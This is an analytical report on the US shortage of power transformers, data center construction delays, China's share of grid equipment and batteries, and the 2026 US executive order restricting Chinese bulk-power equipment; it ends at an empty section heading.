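A company can buy ovens and winding machines for a new transformer factory, but it has to train the workers who wind the coils. Their mistakes may not show up until the final test, when the transformer is nearly complete.

Custom designs make the shortage worse. Gordon (2026) points out in *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity* that each utility orders equipment to its own specifications. Engineers must therefore design many orders individually, workers get less practice at any one design, and a factory cannot safely build units for stock in a quiet year. The experts RTO Insider's writer met knew of only one customer that had standardized its transformers.

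Manufacturers also had financial reasons to delay expansion, since margins have historically been low and a new plant pays off only if demand lasts. R Street Institute's *Low-Energy Fridays* says federal rules on transformer design gave companies another reason to delay investment. That explanation fits small transformers better than large ones, because federal efficiency standards apply to the distribution units that serve neighborhoods and buildings. The rules could still affect large transformers indirectly by changing which core steel the mills expect to sell.

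Only one American mill, the Cleveland-Cliffs plant in Butler, Pennsylvania, makes grain-oriented electrical steel. *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain* (Alimento, 2026) identifies the steel as one of the chief bottlenecks. The steel's quality matters as well as its quantity, because a transformer's core wastes energy constantly, even when the data center is drawing little power. Gordon recommends a second domestic supplier and investment in better grades.

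Transformer factories can import the steel or pre-cut cores, but they pay tariffs on both, as well as on copper. These tariffs raise costs for American transformer makers, though they are meant to help American industry. Gordon would lower the tariffs and support the factories through tax credits instead. Depending on a single mill is risky because it could close or break down, but it gives no foreign government control over the supply.

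### How large the shortage is

Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* puts the 2026 US shortfall at 15 percent for power transformers and 8 percent for substations. The energy research firm finds the shortage worst at 100 MVA and above, about the size in the example. It also reports that data center developers have turned to Chinese manufacturers for faster delivery of transformers in this range.

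A year earlier, the firm estimated a 30 percent shortfall for power transformers, according to Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. Waits can grow even as the shortfall shrinks. If customers order 100 transformers in a year and factories deliver 85, the backlog grows by 15, or about two months of output. The wait will keep getting longer until factories speed up or customers cancel orders.

Demand for transformers has grown much faster than manufacturers expected. Between 2019 and 2025, demand rose 116 percent for substation transformers and 274 percent for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's voltage for the grid, according to Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026). Prices rose about 80 percent in five years.

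Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao of Johns Hopkins University are less alarmed about the present than Wood Mackenzie. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports their estimates for 2030:

| Case | Transformer shortfall | Shortfall in other grid equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Modest demand growth | None | 16 percent |
| High demand growth | Almost 15 percent | 30 percent |
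| High growth and a trade disruption | About 25 percent | 36 percent |

Shortages in the Johns Hopkins study begin in 2027 at the earliest, whereas Wood Mackenzie already finds one. The Johns Hopkins researchers focus on whether the country will have enough copper, steel and other materials, so they may miss a current shortage of factory slots and winders. They also expect steel and nickel to be nearly impossible to source by 2030. That seems too pessimistic for metals with large world markets, because higher prices would draw supply away from other uses.

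Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that there is no shortage. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings, and that utilities wait longer because they buy only from familiar manufacturers. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and utilities have good reasons to check an unfamiliar supplier, since a failed transformer can take years to replace. But the delivery times he quotes suggest that some factories have spare capacity for buyers willing to consider manufacturers they don't know.

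### Why reported lead times differ

Published lead times for transformers range from about one year to five, largely because they measure different things. How long waits used to be is also uncertain. Dvorkin and Yao find that lead times rose over four years from about six months to more than two years. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* gives lead times for high-power units of 24 to 30 months before 2020 and up to five years now. The six-month figure probably includes smaller transformers, and the Tom's Hardware figures compare a typical past wait with the longest current ones.

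| Time | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 14 months | A broker's offer, counted from approval of the drawings | Power Magazine |
| 128 weeks (2.5 years) | Average for power transformers in a survey from the second quarter of 2025 | Power Magazine |
| 144 weeks (2.8 years) | Average for generator step-up transformers in the same survey | Power Magazine |
| Up to 4 years | Longest queues for some high-capacity units | Reuters |
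| Up to 5 years | Longest waits for high-power units | Tom's Hardware |
| 5 years | How far ahead some utilities place orders | Alimento |

The best estimate of an ordinary wait for a large transformer is two and a half years. Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) gives the same average. Utility Dive reports that the American Public Power Association's average is three years, but that figure covers only high-voltage units. A buyer who needs an unusually large or complicated transformer could well wait four or five years. A utility that orders five years ahead may simply want to secure a place in the queue.

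If Tarver's figure of about 13 months is roughly what a factory with free capacity needs, design work and queuing make up more than half of the average wait. A large company can avoid much of the queue by paying in advance. A consultant told Reuters that developers often pay extra or buy production slots early, sometimes before they have a specific project. Small utilities can rarely afford this. Microsoft or Google therefore probably waits less than the average lead time, while a rural electric company probably waits longer.

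### How many data centers are late

The claim that half of America's new data centers are late comes from a worldwide count from February 2026. Sightline Climate (2026), a market research firm, tracked data centers larger than 50 megawatts that developers had announced since 2024. About 140 projects, with 16 gigawatts of capacity, were due to open in 2026. Of that capacity, 5 gigawatts were under construction and the other 11 had only been announced. Sightline estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the year's capacity would open late.

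The middle of that range is 40 percent, but news reports tended to pick one end. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported that about one-third of the data centers would be late or might never open. In April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data to report on the United States, where about 12 gigawatts were due in 2026 and a third of that was under construction. Bloomberg expected close to half of the planned projects to be delayed or canceled. The Tom's Hardware headline then presented this forecast as something that had already happened.

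Sightline's method is reasonable for projects due in 2026. A large data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, so a site that was empty in February would probably not open by December. The method is much less informative for projects due in 2027. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) repeats a count from around April in which 6.3 of the 21.5 gigawatts announced for 2027 were under construction, but a project due in December 2027 could still start in autumn 2026 and finish on time.

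In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) object that many of the announced projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Some had no customer, permits or equipment on order. The three find from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for data centers that big cloud companies build themselves in North America, and by less than 5 percent for those that other developers build and rent out. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing database, but their criticism of the denominator is sound, because counting every announcement makes the delay rate depend on how many developers announce projects they cannot build.

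Even Sightline's numbers are compatible with rapid growth. If half of the 16 gigawatts were delayed, 8 would still open, compared with a record of nearly 6 in 2025. A Sightline analyst said in February that 2026 was on track to beat that record, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

None of these counts separates the delays that equipment caused. Sightline blames power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition together, and a quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get power, Latitude Media reports. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe three delays in more detail:

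- At a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius, the developer planned to finish the first 50 megawatts in four months and took 10 or 11. Late deliveries from suppliers accounted for two months of the delay, and most of the rest came from installing and testing equipment.
- Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, fell behind because of permits, weather and a redesign for new Nvidia servers. The SemiAnalysts suspect that an exploding transformer also contributed.
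- Oracle's campus in New Mexico lacks a gas pipeline and has had trouble with permits. They now expect it in 2029.

A shortage of transformers was not the main cause of delay in any of the three examples. Three examples are too few to establish a national rate, and they leave out projects that developers moved or never started for lack of equipment. But they do not support the idea that transformer shortages explain most of the delays.

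Dvorkin and Yao attribute up to two-thirds of the expected equipment shortfall to data centers, whose developers can outbid utilities. In *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), Dvorkin says households will face higher bills and less reliable power as a result.

### What could relieve the shortage

Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to North American transformer production since 2023, according to Power Magazine. Hitachi Energy is building a $457 million plant for large power transformers in South Boston, Virginia, due in 2028. Siemens Energy's first US factory for large power transformers, in Charlotte, North Carolina, should open in late 2026 or early 2027. Much of the other investment is for smaller units.

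The $2 billion is about a sixteenth of the estimated cost of Stargate Abilene, so AI companies could easily finance more factories. Advance payments and long contracts already help by assuring manufacturers of future sales. Money is less effective at shortening construction, which takes two to three years, or the wait for parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of three to five years for the insulated terminals on tap changers from one German supplier, Reinhausen. A new factory cannot finish its transformers without these terminals. Gordon expects the shortage to last through 2030, and the consultant who spoke to Reuters doubts that current expansions will fully close the gap within five years.

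Standard transformer designs would let factories build the same unit repeatedly and let one customer use another's spare. They would also make stockpiling more practical. Gordon thinks a useful government reserve would be very difficult to create while transformers differ so much. Standard designs suit a company building ten similar data centers better than a utility that has to match decades-old substations.

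Some developers refurbish old transformers to use until new ones arrive. This can save a project a year or more, but only if someone has a unit of the right voltage and size to spare. Utilities also need to repair or replace their own aging transformers, and they compete with developers for the same parts and workers.

On-site generation avoids the wait for a grid connection. Small gas generators can often supply a site at 11 to 15 kilovolts without a large transformer, but bigger power plants usually need generator step-up transformers, which on average take even longer to get than other power transformers. Gas turbines are also scarce, and a site with its own power plant can still have to wait for a pipeline, as Oracle's project did.

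Solid-state transformers use a different design, but most of those designed for data centers would not replace the large transformer at the grid connection. They take in power at tens of kilovolts or less, so they would replace equipment inside the site. They use semiconductor switches to turn the 60-cycle current into one that alternates thousands of times a second, which allows a smaller core. For a given voltage and magnetic field, the core area needed shrinks as the frequency rises, so at 10,000 cycles a second it could in theory be about 170 times smaller. The actual reduction is smaller because core materials for high frequencies generally work with weaker fields. Solid-state transformers can also supply direct current to the racks.

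## How much grid equipment China makes and the United States buys

American developers can often get a transformer sooner from China than from a familiar supplier. How much they would lose if those sales stopped depends on four quantities that news reports tend to mix up: China's share of the world's factory capacity, its exports, its share of American imports, and the Chinese parts inside equipment from other countries. China may have more than half of the world's capacity to make transformers, but in 2025 it supplied less than 2 percent of the large power transformers the United States imported.

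### Where the 60 percent comes from

China is usually said to have 60 percent of the world's transformer capacity, a figure that comes from the China Electricity Council, the association of China's power companies. *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (Pan, 2026) cites Cai Yiqing, secretary-general of the council's equipment branch, as saying that China makes about 60 percent of all transformers. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, attributes the figure to Cai but applies it to production capacity. Hao Yingjie, secretary-general of the whole council, also spoke of capacity in December, according to *占全球六成！我国变压器产能全球第一* (央视新闻, 2026), a report from China's state television news.

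The percentage has since spread abroad. A chart from the international renewable energy network REN21, *China's Share of Global Manufacturing in Selected Energy Technologies, as of 2025*, gives a split of 60 to 40. Its source for transformers is a People's Daily article that appeared eight days after Pan's. Different publications that give the number may well be repeating one association's estimate.

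Capacity and output can also differ a lot. Suppose China has 60 units of capacity and the rest of the world has 40. If Chinese factories run at two-thirds of capacity while foreign ones run at full capacity, each side makes 40 units and China's share of production is 50 percent. In *How Transformer Shortages and System Dynamics Threaten America’s AI Ambitions*, Powell puts Chinese manufacturers' market share at the same 50 percent and adds that they do not dominate transformers the way China dominates rare earths.

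The council's officials did not say whether they measured transformers by number, total capacity in MVA or value in yuan. China has around 3,000 transformer companies, according to CGTN, and most of them presumably make small units. China's share would therefore be higher by number than by capacity, and neither figure would measure its share of the largest transformers.

Still, a share of around half is easy to believe. China uses about a third of the world's electricity and is expanding its grid quickly. *Power Surge*, a chapter by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, estimates that the low-carbon generation China added in 2024 exceeded Germany's annual electricity use. Every new power plant needs transformers. The 60 percent figure is good enough to show that China is by far the largest producer, but not for calculations that depend on the exact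 number.

Some of this capacity belongs to foreign companies. Swiss-based Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer maker, exports from its factories in China, and its China president told Pan's news service that he expected strong growth. In a cutoff, a plant's location matters more than its ownership, because Beijing can stop exports from a foreign-owned plant in China as easily as from a Chinese-owned one.

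### What China exports

Chinese customs recorded transformer exports of 64.6 billion yuan ($8.9 billion) in 2025, 36 percent more than in 2024. Pan reports that the average price rose by about a third, to 205,000 yuan ($28,200). These figures imply that China exported about 315,000 transformers, about 2 percent more than the year before, so nearly all of the growth in export value came from higher prices or larger units. The average price also indicates that most of these transformers were small, since a large power transformer costs millions of dollars.

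In the first ten months of 2026, China's transformer exports reached 64.2 billion yuan, up 23 percent and already close to the total for 2025. In dollars they came to $9.35 billion, up 28 percent, according to 观察者网's *国产电力“心脏”全球爆单* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site that cites an exporters' association. Growth was higher in dollars because the yuan had risen against the dollar. Exports of units between 400 and 500 MVA more than tripled, but that could reflect a small starting number, such as an increase from 10 transformers to 33.

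The United States became the largest buyer again, with purchases of $1.13 billion, up 75 percent in a year and equal to 12 percent of the total. According to Caixin's *China's Power-Equipment Makers Ride AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), the United States was also China's largest customer for power equipment as a whole in 2025, but its share had fallen from 8.3 to 6.3 percent. In China Daily's *Chinese firms unfazed by US grid equipment curbs* (2026), leading Chinese manufacturers said that little of their revenue comes directly from American customers. Direct sales exclude equipment that reaches the United States through other countries.

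Whether world capacity or American import share matters more depends on whether China cuts off all foreign buyers or only American ones. If China stopped exporting transformers altogether, buyers in Southeast Asia, Europe and the Middle East would turn to the Korean and European factories that Americans also use. The United States would then face a much worse shortage even if it had bought nothing from China. If China cut off only American buyers, it would sell those transformers to other customers, and world supply would not shrink. Some of the factories that lost those customers to China could then serve the United States, though adapting their designs would take time.

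### Reconciling the American import figures

Estimates of China's share of US transformer imports range from under 2 percent to more than half. The highest is in the commission's chapter. The others come from *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, a lobby group that favors tariffs; *Make It in America* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank; and Wood Mackenzie.

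| What the figure covers | Chinese share or number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customs heading 8504, by value, 2025 | 10 percent (27 percent in 2020) | Coalition for a Prosperous America |
| Large power transformers, 2025 | 1.8 percent | Center for American Progress, quoted by 观察者网 |
| Medium transformers, 2025 | 3.3 percent | Same |
| Small distribution transformers, 2025 | 5 percent | Same |
| "Low-voltage transformers" | More than half | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
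| "High-power" units, January to October 2025 | More than 8,000 (under 1,500 in all of 2022) | Wood Mackenzie, quoted by Coalition for a Prosperous America |

Heading 8504 covers inductors and static converters as well as transformers. Static converters include phone chargers, solar inverters and the power supplies inside servers. The coalition counts $35.4 billion of imports under this heading in 2025, including $3.6 billion from China.

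China's export figures suggest roughly how much of that $3.6 billion was transformers. If sales to the United States grew 75 percent to $1.13 billion in ten months of 2026, they were about $645 million in the same months of 2025, or about $775 million over a full year. That is little more than a fifth of the coalition's figure. Customs records from two countries never match exactly, but most of the $3.6 billion was probably chargers, power supplies and other converters.

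The Climate Leadership Council avoids this problem by using seven narrower codes that cover only transformers. In its data for the year to July 2026, Mexico supplies 34 percent of US imports by value, compared with 18 percent in the coalition's figures for the whole heading. Even the narrower codes include transformers of up to 1 kilovolt-ampere, which can fit in a hand. The commission's "low-voltage" category may also consist largely of small transformers, which would explain how China can supply more than half of that category but only 5 percent of small distribution transformers.

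China's share of imports under the heading fell from 27 to 10 percent mainly because total imports more than doubled. Its sales fell by only about a sixth, from $4.3 billion to $3.6 billion. Tariffs kept China from sharing in the growth but removed little of the existing trade.

### How 8,000 transformers can be a small share

The transformers' low average price mostly explains how Wood Mackenzie's count of 8,000 units fits with a share of only 1.8 percent. If all of the estimated $645 million went on those units, they cost about $81,000 each on average. At that price, few of them can have been large power transformers. Most were probably medium-sized machines of a few MVA, which data centers use to reduce the voltage of the site's internal network to the level used in the computer halls.

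A big campus needs hundreds of these. Take a site of 1.2 gigawatts, the planned size of Stargate Abilene, and ignore spares:

| | Large | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each transformer | 100 MVA | 2.5 MVA |
| Number needed | 12 | 480 |
| Assumed price of each | $4 million | $80,000 |
| Total cost | $48 million | $38 million |

If China supplied all the medium transformers and none of the large ones, it would have 98 percent of the units and 44 percent of the value. China's share by value is much lower nationwide, because utilities also buy large transformers, mostly from elsewhere. Heading 8504 also covers billions of dollars of converters, so 8,000 units at $81,000 each would make up only about 2 percent of imports under that heading.

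For a data center, the most useful measure is how many MVA Chinese factories supply in each size class, along with how soon another manufacturer could deliver the same equipment. Measuring by value understates the importance of cheap equipment that a site cannot open without, and counting units gives a transformer for one computer hall the same weight as the one that feeds the entire campus.

Chinese units probably make up a larger share of data centers' large transformer imports than of the country's as a whole. Wood Mackenzie finds that utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers since an earlier US ban. Most of the large Chinese units therefore probably go to data centers. If data centers buy a fifth of all imported large transformers, including every Chinese one, a Chinese share of 1.8 percent of national imports would be 9 percent of data centers' imports. That share could be higher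 in 2026, given how quickly Chinese sales have grown.

American factories met 20 percent of the country's demand for large power transformers in 2025 and about half of its demand for distribution transformers, according to *Solving the Gridlock*, by the energy research group RMI. China's 1.8 percent share of imports was therefore about 1.4 percent of the total supply of large units. Without those Chinese units, a national shortfall of 15 percent would grow to about 16 percent. That would hardly matter to most buyers, but a developer whose Chinese transformer was due next month could be delayed by a year or more.

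Utility executives who visited a Chinese transformer factory in January 2026 found that about half the units on the floor were bound for the United States. This often repeated anecdote suggests much heavier dependence, but a factory that invites American utilities probably specializes in American orders, so the visit is weak evidence about the other 3,000 companies.

### The Vietnam figures

The coalition suspects that China's direct share understates its sales because some Chinese transformers reach the United States through Southeast Asia. All of its figures for this trade use heading 8504:

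| | 2020 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese exports to Vietnam | $1.5 billion | $3.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| US imports from Vietnam | $0.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $1.4 billion (before rounding) |

The coalition calls this near match "a signature of potential transshipment". If a trader in Vietnam relabeled Chinese goods and sent them on to the United States, both numbers would rise together. Tariffs give traders a motive to do this, and the increase in Chinese exports is large enough to account for all of the new American imports.

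But two totals can match without containing the same goods. Vietnam also assembles servers, and by the coalition's count, American imports of servers and similar computers from Vietnam rose from $2.1 billion to $34.4 billion over these five years. Servers need power supplies, which fall under heading 8504 when Vietnam buys them from China but under a different heading when it exports them inside servers. That trade would raise Chinese exports to Vietnam under 8504 even if no transformers were relabeled, and Vietnamese factories could have made the transformers and chargers that went to the United States.

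Chinese exports to Thailand rose by $1.1 billion, and American imports from Thailand rose by $2.5 billion. The coalition interprets this as a mixture of real Thai production and some rerouted Chinese goods. If a one-to-one ratio between the two increases indicates rerouting and a one-to-two ratio indicates partial rerouting, it is hard to think of a result that would have cleared either country.

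Comparing the flows by product and month would provide better evidence. For example, if Chinese exports of 50 MVA transformers to Vietnam jumped after a tariff increase, and American imports of the same type from Vietnam rose a few weeks later at similar weights, relabeling would be the likely cause. Inspectors could also visit the supposed Vietnamese manufacturer to see whether it has winding machines.

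Even if all of the $1.4 billion increase in imports from Vietnam were Chinese goods, along with another $1.1 billion from Thailand, China's share under the heading would rise only from 10 to about 17 percent, well below its old share of 27 percent.

### Chinese parts in other countries' transformers

A transformer that workers really did build in Mexico may still contain Chinese steel, wire or insulation. The Climate Leadership Council calls this indirect exposure and treats it as a separate risk. In principle one could add it up country by country:

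indirect exposure = sum over suppliers of (share of US imports × Chinese share of their inputs)

If Chinese parts made up 20 percent of the value of Mexican transformers, for example, Mexico's 34 percent share of imports would add about 7 percentage points to American exposure to China. That is several times the exposure from buying large transformers directly from China.

Public evidence on China's share of transformer inputs is much weaker than on finished machines. The Heritage Foundation (2023), a conservative think tank, describes every transformer component except the core steel as imported, "mainly from China". That is too sweeping, since the tap-changer terminals with some of the longest waits, for example, come from a German company. RMI more cautiously finds "some direct and indirect exposure". It also points out that recent investment in American factories has gone mostly into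 final assembly, so a transformer from a new plant in Virginia could depend on the same foreign materials as an imported one.

The value of an input is also a poor guide to how much a factory depends on it. A factory that loses 20 percent of its copper can make fewer transformers or pay more for copper from elsewhere. If it loses a cheap insulator that only one supplier makes to the right specification, it cannot finish any transformers. It would therefore be more useful to ask manufacturers which parts they could not replace within six months than what the parts cost.

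### Batteries and the rest of the power equipment

China leads at every stage of battery production. It makes more than three-quarters of the world's batteries. Most large storage batteries use lithium iron phosphate (LFP) in the cathode, the positive electrode, and China makes 99 percent of that cathode material and over 98 percent of LFP cells. China supplied 59 percent of US lithium-ion battery imports by value in 2025, down from a peak of 71 percent in 2023, according to the coalition.

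American production has grown quickly, but mainly at the later stages. By early 2026, US factories could assemble about 70 gigawatt-hours of storage systems a year, ten times as much as in 2023. They could make 20 gigawatt-hours of cells, roughly a third of what the market needs. Nobody outside China makes LFP cathode material on a large scale, so moving cell production to Michigan or Kentucky lowers the import share but leaves manufacturers dependent on China. Ford's planned LFP factory also uses technology licensed from China's CATL, the world's largest battery maker.

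| Equipment | China's place in world production | China's share of US imports, 2025 | Further up the supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | Perhaps half or more of all transformers | 1.8 percent | Some Chinese parts, amount uncertain |
| Switchgear | A major producer | 6 percent (14 percent in 2020) | Some Chinese parts possible |
| Lithium-ion batteries | More than three-quarters | 59 percent | 99 percent of LFP cathode material |
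| Inverters | A leading producer | Mixed with chargers in heading 8504 | Chips from several countries |
| Optical transceivers | First by revenue | Mixed with other network equipment | American chips in many Chinese modules |

Switchgear is the least dependent on China. Mexico supplies 40 percent of US switchgear imports, and relabeled Chinese goods cannot explain that share, because China sent Mexico only $0.46 billion of switchgear between 2020 and 2025, while Mexico sent the United States $41.5 billion. These figures cover only assembled panels. Circuit breakers and other parts fall under different customs headings, so Mexican switchgear may still contain Chinese components.

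Inverters turn direct current from batteries or solar panels into alternating current. The commission ranks China as a leading producer, but the trade data group inverters with other converters. Optical transceivers are the modules that carry data between racks as light. Chinese companies earn more from them than companies from any other country, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Data Center Vulnerabilities Exposed Amid Chinese Power Equipment Reliance* (2026), which summarizes reporting by CNBC.

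Chinese exports of electric vehicles, solar products and lithium batteries together rose 46.5 percent in the first ten months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's foreign trade growth picks up pace on stellar imports* (2026). World demand for Chinese batteries is evidently growing while the American share of imports falls.

### Which of these are chokepoints

The table applies the four conditions for a chokepoint to a Chinese cutoff of American data centers.

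| Equipment | Concentrated in China? | Hard to substitute? | Slow to replace? | Could Beijing enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | Not for American buyers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Medium transformers | Partly | No | Somewhat | Yes |
| Switchgear | No | No | Somewhat | Yes |
| LFP cells and cathode material | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Inverters | Partly | No | Somewhat | Partly |
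| Optical transceivers | Partly | Yes | Somewhat | Partly |

Large transformers fail the test because the United States already buys nearly all of them from countries other than China. They come close to passing only when factories outside China have no spare capacity. Buyers then have no quick alternative to a Chinese unit, even though Korean or Mexican ones would work just as well. That weakness should fade as new factories open. Medium transformers deserve more attention than they get because data centers need so many of them, but they are easier to build than large ones, and many more companies make them.

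LFP cathode material meets the conditions best. General Motors has been importing CATL's LFP cells despite total tariffs of about 80 percent, because it and its partner LG will not have their own American production until 2027. GM evidently has no good alternative in the short run. Replacing Chinese supply would require new cathode plants as well as cell factories, and China has restricted exports of the production technology since July 2025.

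Enforcement would be harder than one would expect from the production figures. A Korean company can buy Chinese cathode material, make cells from it in a third country and sell them to an American customer. To stop this, Beijing would have to control what foreign companies do with the material, much as the United States controls what they do with chips made using American tools.

The damage to AI would also be smaller than the damage to the grid. The coalition estimates that older lead-acid batteries meet about 90 percent of American demand for uninterruptible power supplies, so most data centers could keep their backup systems. The large lithium batteries beside a data center mainly help it connect to the grid sooner by letting it draw less power at peak times. Nickel-based lithium cells could do the same job. If LFP cells are about 35 percent cheaper to make, as the coalition reports, nickel-based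 cells cost about 50 percent more. An AI company could afford that, because all electrical equipment together makes up less than a tenth of a data center's construction cost. But a utility that buys batteries to store cheap solar power might give up the project at the higher price.

Ranking the same goods by security risk gives quite a different order. Benich, Stewart and Krejsa argue in *Electrotech Moneyball* that the greatest risk lies in inverter firmware, battery management software and other controls that an outsider might reach over a network. They would let American companies keep buying battery cells on the world market, even from less trusted sellers. That makes sense against sabotage, since a cell by itself cannot receive commands. It offers little protection against a supply cutoff, because cells are harder to replace than inverters, which several American and European companies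 already make.

Optical transceivers could matter more to AI than any of the grid equipment, because a company cannot train a large model across many racks without them. American companies such as Coherent and Lumentum also make transceivers, but they would struggle to replace the Chinese suppliers quickly while demand is growing so fast. China would have trouble enforcing a cutoff, though, because Innolight and Eoptolink also produce in Thailand. Washington could also retaliate by withholding the American signal-processing chips, from companies such as Marvell and Broadcom, that many of their modules depend on.

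## US restrictions on Chinese grid equipment

On August 26, 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the US power system and authorized the energy secretary to stop Americans from buying some of it. Unlike the US refusal to sell chips to China, this policy limits American purchases, so it succeeds if the grid becomes safer, whether or not Chinese manufacturers suffer.

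An import restriction on grid equipment is easier to enforce than an export control on chips. The buyer is in the United States, a large transformer stays where it is installed for decades, and Washington can enforce the restriction without help from the Netherlands or Malaysia. The difficulty is finding out who made the parts and software inside a machine, especially one assembled in a third country.

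### Evidence for the two risks

Trump gave two reasons for the emergency. Foreign equipment might contain "digital backdoors" that let another country control it remotely, and a trade disruption could end the supply of equipment that Americans depend on.

Most public evidence of the first risk concerns inverters. In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had taken apart some Chinese solar inverters and found undocumented communication devices. One of its two unnamed sources said experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. An undocumented radio could let someone reach the equipment without going through its owner's firewall. But Reuters did not name the manufacturers or establish how many units the experts had examined, and a radio can also be there for maintenance.

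Reuters also reported that someone in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, in an incident connected with a commercial dispute between two suppliers. The incident is better evidence than the radios because the equipment stopped working. It also suggests that a saboteur would not need a hidden device. Many manufacturers can update their inverters over the internet, and anyone who controls the updates can probably turn the inverters off.

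Official statements mostly describe what could happen. A task force quoted in projectfinance.law's *Foreign Inverter Ban* warned that foreign manufacturers may be able to shut down solar plants or push extra power onto local lines, damaging equipment and perhaps causing an outage. There is even less public evidence about transformers. Derentz, Willey and Bazilian (2026), in *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right*, mention that the US government once seized and examined a Chinese-built transformer, but the government has not published what it found.

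The evidence for the second risk, a cutoff of Chinese supply, is mainly China's dominance in batteries and its limits on exporting the technology to make them. In the short run, a ban does little to protect against a cutoff, because it also deprives American buyers of Chinese equipment. A transformer already imported from China can work for decades without its manufacturer, so buyers could protect themselves by stockpiling Chinese units now. The argument for a ban is that, in the longer term, investors will build American factories more readily if they know that cheaper Chinese equipment won't come back.

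### Which parts could carry out a command

*Securing the Bulk-Power System While Advancing Speed and Affordability*, by Krejsa and Benich of Carnegie Mellon University, is a guide for officials carrying out the order. The paper classifies equipment by whether it can receive instructions.

| Group | Examples | Can it carry out a remote command? | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-programmable hardware | Transformer cores and windings, battery cells, power lines | No | Disclose the country of origin and test the equipment |
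| Containable electronics | Inverter power stages, sensors, meters | Only within limits set by a trusted controller | Buy from allies or approve suppliers in advance |
| Control layers | Inverter firmware, battery management controllers, substation automation, update services | Yes | Review each transaction and apply the strictest sourcing limits |

Nearly all of a 400-ton transformer belongs in the first row. The exceptions are small electronic parts, such as the temperature monitors and the tap changer's controller, which a buyer can often order from another company. A manufacturer could in theory weaken the insulation so that the transformer fails early, but it could not choose the day of the failure, and factory tests would catch many such faults.

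The number of devices one person can control matters more than the size of each device. Suppose a grid keeps enough power in reserve to survive the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. Losing one 2.5-megawatt inverter would do no harm, but an attacker who controlled the update service for 1,500 of them could disconnect 3,750 megawatts at once, more than the reserve could replace.

A rule written against sabotage will fit a supply cutoff badly, because battery cells, among the hardest goods to replace, cannot receive a command.

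### What the August order allows

The government renumbered the White House's order *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* from 14420 to 14421, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026).

No product is illegal under the order until the energy secretary makes two findings about a transaction, which can be a purchase, import, transfer or installation:

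1. A company tied to a "Covered Foreign Entity" designed, developed, made or supplied the equipment, one of its critical components, its software, or a related service such as maintenance or remote access.
2. The transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorized access or supply disruption, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on infrastructure or the economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety.

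A Covered Foreign Entity is a country under a US arms embargo or related sanctions, or any person or company that such a country's government owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The secretary can add others. Martin (2026), in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, counts 24 countries, most of which sell the United States no grid equipment. Ben Boucher, a supply chain analyst at Wood Mackenzie, told Latitude Media that 99.9 percent of the affected imports by value trace back to China.

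Boucher considers it unclear how officials will treat Chinese companies' factories in other countries. The order's text seems to cover them because a Covered Foreign Entity owns them. It also seems to cover Hitachi Energy's factories in China because they are under Chinese jurisdiction. Companies may be able to avoid the prohibition by assembling equipment in the United States. The prohibition applies to "foreign-produced" equipment, defined as equipment not manufactured, produced or assembled in the United States. Read literally, that would let a company import Chinese cells and controllers and assemble them in Texas. But the order also forbids evasion, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) warns that Chinese components and firmware could still cause problems for an American-assembled product.

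The order applies to the "bulk-power system", meaning the equipment needed to run the transmission network and the generation needed to keep it reliable. This includes transmission lines rated at 69 kilovolts or more and excludes local distribution. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, generally uses a 100-kilovolt threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that the order's 69-kilovolt threshold may apply only to transmission lines, so a lower-voltage battery or control system at a power plant could still be covered.

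The order covers transactions "initiated" after August 26 but does not define "initiated", and it overrides earlier contracts and permits. A developer who ordered a Chinese transformer in 2025 might therefore be unable to import it in 2027. The secretary can also grant licenses, accept safeguards in place of a ban, and publish a list of approved equipment and vendors.

The secretary can require owners to monitor, isolate, replace or remove equipment already in use, after considering reliability, safety and the availability of replacements. Foley & Lardner's *Grid Security Redux* (2026) identifies a second power to require replacement elsewhere in the order, one not expressly limited to the listed equipment or to Covered Foreign Entities. The order does not specify who would pay. Clifford Chance (2026) notes that it gives no indication that owners would be compensated, or granted relief if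 they miss federal deadlines as a result. Boucher expects removals only for a few high-risk suppliers, because he estimates that removing every Chinese battery would put 95 percent of American storage systems out of service.

### The 2020 order and the coming rules

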